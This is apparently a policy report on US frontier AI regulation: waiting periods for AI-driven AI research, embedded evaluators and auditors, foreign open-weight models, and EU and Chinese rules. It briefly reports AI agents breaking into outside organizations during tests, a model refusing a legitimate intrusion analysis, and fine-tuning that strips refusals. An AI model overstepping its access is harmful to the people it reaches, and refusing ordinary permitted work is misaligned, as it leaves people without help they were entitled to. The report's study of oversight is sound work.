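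Amodei's waiting period would be easier to enforce in one respect, because a regulator can check a date. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps logs of who uses it and for what. An evaluator could search those logs for staff who used the new model during the wait to write training code or design experiments for its successor. Some cases would be borderline, such as an engineer who asks the model to fix a single bug, but an agency could write rules for those.

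What should trigger the waiting period is less obvious. If only a "much stronger" model has to wait, a company can avoid the wait by making small improvements. Suppose the law applied to any model at least 10 percent better than its predecessor on some agreed measure. Five successive improvements of 9 percent would never trigger a wait, yet the final model would be 54 percent better than the original. Congress could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

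A general limit on AI improving AI would be harder to define. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three useful measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. But if AI writes nearly all of a company's code while people choose the experiments, officials could still disagree about whether people are in charge or merely approve what AI has built.

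### What evaluators can see today

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can remove confidential information. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts and whether their findings relied on the missing material.

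Anthropic's reason is credible, and a country worried about losing its lead has little reason to want the company's best research methods published. But if they stay private, readers have to trust METR's judgment. A federal law could solve much of this problem by giving an official the evidence that the public can't see. The House draft would do this by requiring developers to show auditors unredacted material and letting the government ask for the full audit report. Auditors would also have to say where a company limited their access.

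METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. If people with this much access can't agree on how much AI is speeding up research, an agency would struggle to prove in court that a company had crossed a precise speed limit such as Amodei's. The waiting period would be easier to defend because it requires only a judgment about the new model and a record of how people used it.

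OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Two leading developers therefore already accept embedded evaluators, which makes it hard to argue that the practice would be unworkable. But METR works with both, which suggests that qualified evaluators are scarce. If Congress required audits of every large developer next year, some companies might have to wait for an auditor or hire an inexperienced one.

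Under the House draft, each developer would choose the verification organization that audits it. Charlie Bullock's question about who chooses and pays the auditor under California's plan applies here too. The draft addresses this by licensing auditors. To hold a license, an auditor must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. It loses the license if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. Having the government assign auditors and collect the money to pay them would be safer still.

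Auditors would also have broad immunity from lawsuits. People could sue them only over deaths or serious injuries, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would risk auditing a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But the immunity would remove a strong reason for auditors to be careful, so careful auditing would depend heavily on the agency that issues the licenses.

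### The agency

That agency would be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models, including foreign ones, but has no statute of its own and relies largely on companies to cooperate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form, and a later secretary could close it. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

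The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would authorize $100 million a year for three years, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The center could also charge fees to auditors and large developers. If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including computing and office space, $100 million would pay for 250 people.

A team of 250 could be enough to supervise auditors. If eight companies counted as large frontier developers, the center would receive 16 regular audit reports a year, and the team could read those closely and repeat some of the tests. But the draft gives the center 27 duties, including developing ways to detect AI-generated content, studying hardware supply chains and keeping a list of occupations for AI training. A director who took all of them seriously might have only a few dozen people left for frontier developers.

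Recruitment will also be difficult. The draft lets the center hire technical experts outside the usual civil service rules but caps their pay at roughly the vice president's salary, and frontier developers can offer much more. Some researchers would accept less money to work there, as they do at nonprofit evaluators, but the center would probably lose many of them after a few years. Amodei's plan would need even better staff, because its officials could block a training run and would have to understand it well enough to judge correctly whether to do so.

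One clause in the draft could also undermine the center. It bars any government from using information that an organization gives the center under the center's list of duties to regulate that organization's activity. The clause seems meant to encourage companies to share information voluntarily, but the listed duties include receiving audit results and referring problems to the attorney general. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that the government may not act on what the company has told the center. A court might reject this argument because other parts of the draft are clearly written for enforcement, but Congress could easily rule it out by limiting the clause to information shared voluntarily.

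### The penalty

The draft sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a company that refused an audit for a year could owe $365 million. That is more than a hundred times the largest penalty in the state frontier laws for a single repeat violation. The fine would equal 73 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.7 percent for one with $50 billion. A very large developer could treat it as a cost of doing business, so a fine tied to revenue would work better.

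The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies a court order risks much heavier punishment. Employees who report violations would have protections against retaliation, including the right to get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. These protections may matter more than the fines, because an employee is likely to know about a hidden violation long before an auditor does.

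The law would still depend on officials being willing to enforce it, and an administration that considers AI catastrophe a hoax and invites the heads of AI companies to the White House may not sue those companies. The draft therefore lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue for the same fines and court orders. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold, and if the Justice Department then settled on lenient terms, the state might never be able to resume its case. Congress could let states object to such a settlement before a judge approved it.

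Any company would take Amodei's proposed power to block training seriously, but officials might hesitate to use something so severe. A mistaken order could set a developer back months and lose it a great deal of money. A law could let officials take smaller steps first, such as ordering a developer to repeat a test or reduce a model's access to the company's systems.

### Would developers leave?

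Companies might respond to effective enforcement by threatening to move abroad. Moving its headquarters would do little to help a company avoid rules on models sold in the United States, unless it also gave up its American customers. Moving could be more useful for avoiding rules on what companies do before a sale, such as a limit on using AI to build better AI. The threat is therefore more serious for Amodei's plan than for the House draft.

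Data centers are hard to move. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the largest AI data center in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of its computing capacity. Training that took 100 days in Tennessee would take nearly four years at the Huawei site, if both ran equally efficiently. An American company would probably choose Europe or the Persian Gulf over China, but it would have to find or build the capacity there, and many possible destinations have their own AI rules.

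A developer that moved its headquarters abroad would also need chips, and the US government controls much of the supply. The developer would lose the exemption for American buyers in the November export rule, and would need a license for advanced chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. The government could also stop it from taking its models abroad. In June, officials cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, which showed that they were prepared to treat access to a model as an export.

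A developer's staff might not follow it abroad either. Researchers have homes and families, and many of them want stricter rules. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI development are unlikely to emigrate to escape the kind of rules they asked for. Funding ties a developer to the United States less than staff do, since investors can put money into a company almost anywhere.

No frontier developer is known to have left the United States to avoid AI rules, but those rules have been light, so this is only modest evidence that developers would stay under stricter ones. There is better evidence that a company can move its training abroad without relocating, as Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly done in Southeast Asia. American developers also have foreign sites. OpenAI announced a large data center project in Abu Dhabi in 2025, for business reasons rather than to escape regulation,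 and Google DeepMind does frontier research in London.

An engineer in California can direct a training run in Abu Dhabi, so a law that applied only to American data centers would be easy to avoid. The law should apply to the company that directs the work. The House draft partly does this, since its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the training takes place. But American courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence that covers training abroad by American companies and their subsidiaries.

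It would be harder to prevent new companies from starting abroad than to keep existing ones from leaving. Researchers who leave a large developer to start their own company could choose London or Abu Dhabi from the beginning, with no American headquarters to give up and few data centers to replace. Chip licenses would still give the US government some influence over them, but strict rules on research could gradually shift new companies abroad even if existing ones stayed.

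## Applying American rules to foreign models

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Eleven days later the company posted the weights for anyone to download, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts. Americans could then buy access from Moonshot, use a copy that an American cloud company was running, or run the model themselves. People in other countries could do the same. A federal law would need a different tool for each of these uses:

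| Use of a foreign model | Whom the law can reach | Main tool | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company sells a hosted service to Americans | The app stores, marketplaces and payment firms it sells through, and any American office | Market-access condition | Users who connect and pay through foreign firms |
| An American cloud company hosts foreign open weights | The cloud company | Duty to offer only models that pass a test | Customers who rent bare chips and load the weights themselves |
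| An American business runs downloaded weights | The business | Disclosure, procurement rules, limits on use in critical infrastructure | Unreported use, and criminals |
| Someone abroad uses the model | Almost no one | Export controls and agreements | Nearly everything |

### Where American law stops

*Extraterritorial reach* is the application of a country's law to conduct or companies outside its territory. American courts presume that Congress did not intend it. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), when it refused to apply American securities law to a fraud claim by Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares on an Australian exchange.

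Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If it doesn't, the court asks whether the conduct the statute regulates took place in the United States.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) applied this test strictly in a trademark case. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from Abitron, a former distributor that put Hetronic's marks on its own products and sold most of them in Europe. Justia's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023) explains that the lower courts had counted all of Abitron's foreign sales. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment. According to the law firm White & Case, the case was decided by where the conduct happened, and the chance that sales abroad might confuse American customers was not enough.

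A federal AI law could run into the same problem. If it only required frontier developers to test their models, a court would probably not apply it to Moonshot's work in Beijing, even if the model later harmed Americans. Congress can avoid this by regulating the sale with a *market-access condition*, which forbids anyone to offer an untested frontier model to American customers. The condition applies to conduct in the United States, so the presumption doesn't matter.

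Congress could instead state in the law that it applies abroad. It did so for securities fraud cases brought by the government less than a month after *Morrison*. But an American court would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no property in the United States. A condition on sales works better because a foreign developer that ignores it loses its American customers.

Such a condition can also cover what a company does in its home country. Congress could require every developer that sells in the United States to admit outside evaluators, wherever it trains its models. Moonshot would have to admit them or stop selling in the United States, and the Chinese government might well decide for it. Tests of the finished model are easier to impose. If the weights are public, officials can run the tests without the developer's help. The US standards agency NIST has already published a preliminary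 analysis of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### TikTok as a test case

In 2024 Congress passed a law that could shut a foreign-controlled service out of the American market without punishing anyone abroad. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act made it unlawful for companies in the United States to distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The penalties applied to businesses such as app stores and hosting companies, and using the app remained legal.

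TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected their argument, by a vote of 9 to 0 according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to such a law, and asked how strict a test the Act had to pass.

If a law targets speech because of its message, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive that test. A content-neutral law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Court treated the TikTok law as content-neutral because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, regardless of what they said. But it stressed the "inherent narrowness"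 of its holding, which it based on TikTok's scale and the sensitivity of the data.

A hosted Chinese AI model raises much the same data concern as TikTok. Employees paste contracts, code and customer records into it, and the text goes to servers that a Chinese company controls. A law that restricted such services to protect data would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, although judges might see less danger in a service with far fewer users than TikTok.

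The data argument mostly stops applying when an American company runs the weights on American servers. The government would then need another reason to restrict the model, and some of the reasons politicians give would raise First Amendment problems. For example, a law against models that repeat the Chinese government's views on Taiwan would target speech for its message. It would be much easier to defend a law against models that help people build biological weapons. A challenger could object that this law also depends on what a model writes, but the government's interest in preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as any it could have.

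A ban on downloading weights would be the hardest to defend. Moonshot could not challenge it under the First Amendment, since the Court repeated in the TikTok case that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. In the 1990s, federal judges in California also treated encryption source code as speech. Weights may get less protection than source code because they are billions of numbers that no one can read. Still, Congress would face less legal risk if it regulated commercial hosting and use.

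Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) reports that after the ruling, TikTok went offline in the United States and came back almost at once. Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores for nearly four weeks, so American intermediaries evidently take such a law seriously. But Trump postponed enforcement for the rest of 2025, although the Act allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. A president who wanted good relations with Beijing could do the same with an AI law, unless Congress also let state attorneys general enforce it.

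### Cloud companies that host foreign weights

A law could bar American cloud companies from offering any frontier model that has not passed federal tests. The government could enforce it because these companies have offices and bank accounts in the United States, and the companies could give testers the weights because they hold a copy of every model they offer. The Great American AI Act would not impose this ban, because its duties fall on developers. Unless Congress added a duty for hosts, a cloud company could lawfully sell access to an untested Chinese model whose developer was beyond the reach of US enforcement.

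A rule for cloud companies would cover much of the American use of the largest models, because the hardware needed to run them is expensive. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips at 141 gigabytes per chip. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would reduce that to about 10 chips. At roughly $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, the hardware would cost between $400,000 and $800,000. A large company can afford to buy it, but most startups and individuals will rent from a cloud company.

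A customer who rents only the chips could still load the weights privately, and the cloud company might not know which model was running. In *Beyond Training*, which rates twenty ways to oversee AI models in use, Ansari (2026) also warns that developers can now fit abilities that once needed a data center into models that run on consumer hardware. Oversight limited to the big cloud companies would miss those models.

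Ansari finds that fine-tuning, further training that a user can do on a downloaded model, removes the model's built-in controls, but that controls on the hosting platform can survive. A host that checks who its customers are and watches for signs of an attack can still catch someone who has trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A federal law should therefore probably require hosts to run such checks, in addition to requiring tests of the model.

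### Businesses that run the weights themselves

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on this kind of use. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

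They examined three companies:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).
- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one, embedded in a larger system, would take up to six months.
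- Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public found out only when an independent developer identified it.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a market-access condition that applied only to sales would not have covered either company. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that customer data goes to China.

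The evidence shows that Chinese models are common in American business, but not that businesses depend on them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from the leading open-model repository. That figure excludes closed American models, which no one can download. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were also Chinese, but OpenRouter is only one seller. Airbnb says its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". The comparison with Huawei is also weaker because DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models at once, while workers had to take Huawei's equipment down from towers.

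Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight program, an "AI bill of materials" that names the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. None of these three measures would stop Airbnb from using Qwen for customer support. Congress was already working on part of the list in September, when it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

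The administration is considering a lighter measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would cost little, and well-known companies with lawyers would probably obey. But the rule would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. Thomson Reuters uses one that it says it has "substantially retrained". If a heavily retrained model no longer counted as Chinese, companies could avoid disclosure by retraining. If it still counted, the label would be a poor guide to how the model behaves.

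In an article for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, questions how a full ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on local servers, or to a version improved by an American startup and then hosted by someone in Europe. Uko (2026) suggests in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true for individuals, but less so for companies like DoorDash, which gave Congress a fairly exact account of its Chinese models when asked.

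### Powers the government already has

The federal government has the most freedom to set rules for the AI it buys. The War Department and some other agencies already bar Chinese models from their systems, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. In the fall of 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted a contract clause with requirements on foreign control of AI. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors need not pass these requirements down to developers who publish their models' code and training data, but developers who publish only the weights are not exempt.

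The clause generally doesn't cover AI that contractors use internally, so it would affect only part of the market. The government has also had trouble keeping track of which models it uses. Reuters found in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations ran on an Alibaba model.

The Commerce Department has had a broader power since 2019. It can block transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control if the technology poses an undue risk. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or updates in the United States, though Americans who already had the software could keep using it. That software soon loses its value without updates. A similar order against Moonshot would do much less to the copies Americans already have, because a downloaded AI model does not depend on its maker in the same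 way.

An order against free model weights could also fail in court. The department's power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whose Berman Amendment exempts information and informational materials. In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok because it exceeded his authority under the act. John Costello, who oversaw the creation of the Commerce office that reviews foreign technology, calls the amendment "a proxy for the First Amendment" in CNAS's *Why a broad US TikTok ban is unlikely to take effect soon*. A file that anyone can download for free looks more like informational material than a software subscription does. Congress could avoid the exception by passing a new statute, as it did with TikTok in 2024.

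*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List in 2025. The list names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American exports. The paper says that listing the laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology, but this seems doubtful because the list controls what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Hugging Face used a model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also called Z.ai, in July 2026, when Zhipu was already on the list. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

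Just Security proposes sending complaints about copying to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. This would not work for downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles but not files sent over the internet.

### Use outside the United States

None of these tools helps much when both the user and the computer running the model are abroad. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to the House report, the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the targets had been American banks, rules for American cloud companies and businesses would have made no difference. The attacker would have broken American law, but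 prosecutors would have had to find and arrest them.

American rules would be even harder to enforce against the Chinese military. The committees found a procurement record for a military network that was to have no internet connection and use models from four Chinese developers. Ansari concludes that none of the twenty methods in *Beyond Training* is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Only chip controls and agreements offer much hope in that case.

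### The same tests for every model

After Kimi K3 came out, American officials floated restrictions ranging from warning letters to a declaration of national emergency. On July 22, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies objected in a letter that losing access to foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence", and cited a survey in which nearly half of founders used open-weight models in their products. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies defended open weights in their own letter.

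Google and OpenAI signed the large companies' letter after first holding back, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on the company's website on July 27, the day Moonshot posted the weights. He conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but argued that it would not stop attackers, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted open and closed models to face the same safety tests instead.

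Amodei also doubted the letter's claim that open models help defenders more than attackers. Zhipu's models are evidence for both sides. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a closed American model refused to analyze the intrusion because it mistook the request for a hacking attempt, so Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 instead. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview had five months earlier. A ban based on nationality would treat the two Zhipu models the same, even though tests could distinguish between them.

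Just Security also proposes requiring every model to pass safety tests before it enters the American market, and letting officials withdraw a model if later tests find a flaw. China would have little basis for calling this unfair, because it requires government approval for every generative AI service, and Help Net Security reports that no American frontier model has received that approval.

Testing foreign and American models equally would remove much of the advantage that foreign developers might gain in the American market. If a test delayed the release of Claude by six weeks, it would also delay Moonshot's Kimi by six weeks. But this works only for rules about the finished model. American officials could not see whether Moonshot had observed Amodei's waiting period before using a new model to build the next. Moonshot could skip the wait, build a better model sooner and then submit it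 to the same test.

The thresholds in current proposals would also apply unevenly to foreign developers. Alibaba easily exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws and the House draft, but a startup that gives its weights away might not. Officials have no reliable way to check how much computation a laboratory in Beijing used. A threshold based on what the model can do avoids both problems, at least once the weights are public.

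Models from different countries would not do equally well on the same tests. In federal tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, according to CNAS (2026). Many Chinese models would probably fail until their developers improved the safeguards. Failing is a fair reason to exclude a model, and exclusion would give its developer a commercial reason to improve it.

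The harder decision is whether to test an open-weight model as its maker released it or after someone has tampered with it. Bot Mutiny cites an estimate that $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. An attacker can do this to any open model, so the realistic test is after tampering. But a very capable open model from any country might fail that test, while a closed model with the same abilities could pass because its maker controls the weights. The rule would then effectively ban the most powerful open models and help Anthropic against its open-weight rivals. Amodei says testing should determine how risky open models are, and he points to research on training methods that might make them safer. Congress would still have to decide how much risk to accept if those methods don't work.

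American developers would also remain at a disadvantage in other countries. A company that releases its models everywhere at once would lose six weeks of sales in Brazil waiting for an American test, while Moonshot could sell there immediately. Congress could let American companies sell abroad before the test was over, but that would defeat much of the test's purpose, since a dangerous model running in Brazil can be used to attack a power grid in Ohio.

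Officials also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, even if the model later fails a test. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. No one could have disabled Kimi K3 for everyone after its weights came out on July 27. If American officials had begun a 45-day review on the day it launched, they would still have had 34 days left when the weights came out. They could then have told cloud companies and businesses to stop using the model, but a criminal with a copy would have kept it.

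The test therefore has to happen before the model is published, which for a foreign model requires the developer's cooperation. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. Some developers may have a commercial reason to cooperate before that happens. The House report notes that new licenses for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that the developers want to earn money from companies like Airbnb. A developer with American revenue to lose might submit its next model for testing before posting the weights, but one that depends on state support and gives its models away to gain influence has much less reason to.

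## What other countries already require

The competitiveness argument assumes that developers abroad face lighter rules than an American law would impose. That is true of Japan and Britain, but European law is already stricter than American law on most of the same points. China, home of the strongest foreign developers, closely regulates the content that AI services show the Chinese public. It does much less to find out whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

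### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules for *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

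The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, every developer must document its model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to release the model, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

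Developers that release a model under an open-source license are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Formally, a Chinese laboratory that lets Europeans download the weights of a very large model therefore has much the same safety duties as OpenAI.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the duties. Developers who follow its safety chapter write a risk framework, use independent evaluators in most cases, and report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

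The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, after the summer's incidents, the Commission's spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion.

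The Commission's AI Office soon began enforcement, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organizations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission has not announced any fine.

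These cases may show a large gap in the Act. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission could answer that once a company sells a model in Europe, the duty to assess and reduce risks covers the model's whole life. That argument is weaker for a model the company never sells. If the lawyers are right, the strictest AI law in the West does not cover the kind of accident that led American governors to ask for rules.

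The AI Office is also small for its task. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. Under a procedure the Commission proposed, evaluators could ask for a model's source code and weights, according to the law firm CMS. The US House bill would authorize enough money for a larger team.

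Europe has delayed other parts of its law. In July 2026 it adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), rules for "high-risk" uses of AI now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product. The amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in force, so the delay is not evidence that Europe is abandoning regulation of frontier models. The amendments also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, from December 2, 2026.

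### China: control of content

China has no single AI statute. It regulates AI through narrower measures, each aimed at one technology or use, on top of its laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. According to DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026), the first measure specifically for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. It covers services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but does not cover models that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

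In China, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. A technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk to assess, mostly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The developer also prepares questions the model should not answer, for example about overthrowing the government, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. No American law requires anything like this before a release, and the First Amendment would probably prevent Congress from copying it.

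The authorities can shut down an unregistered service, and app stores must check that a service is registered before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges against the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic text that its AI generated.

Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, punished the operators of two ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, for breaking the labeling rules in 2026. Chinese developers therefore do face enforcement, including some of the largest companies.

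In 2026, China added a rule on AI companions that bans virtual romantic partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A company needs a security assessment when it launches such a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the University of Cologne. The rule is meant to protect people from addiction and manipulation rather than catastrophe.

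### China: control of dangerous capabilities

China has more guidance than law on the catastrophic risks that concern the American states. In September 2026, a national standards committee published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says extends to AI agents and open-source models. Earlier versions carried no penalties, and Morrison Foerster describes the committee's practice guides as non-binding guidance. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but the clause does not list dangerous capabilities for developers to test for.

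China may adopt binding rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported in September that the country's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that officials are also building a state-led safety benchmark for large models. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) described plans, with no timetable, for standards that would address AI escaping human control. These steps make China less likely to ignore catastrophic risk permanently, but they do not require Moonshot to test whether its next model could help with biological weapons.

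The closest thing to a hard rule is a draft list of export controls that two Chinese ministries published on October 16, 2026, which would add 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a license to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Ministry said such tools could threaten "humanity's common security" if terrorists or criminals obtained them, according to Xie and Huang's Xinhua article *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The list would also protect Chinese secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data.

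For the United States, the important point is how the draft treats open weights. Neither set of Chinese rules does much to stop their release:

- The 2023 measure on generative AI covers services for the public in mainland China. A laboratory that posted weights on an American website, with no service at home, would not have to register under it.
- The draft export list would cover open-sourcing of restricted technology, but the ministry promises automatic licenses that it would grant almost at once. Technology that is already public would fall outside the list, and so would access to a model over the internet.

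Most leading Chinese developers also run public services in China, so their models usually face the content tests anyway. But those tests do little to stop models from complying with dangerous requests. DeepSeek runs a public service in China, yet its model did badly when US officials tested it with malicious requests.

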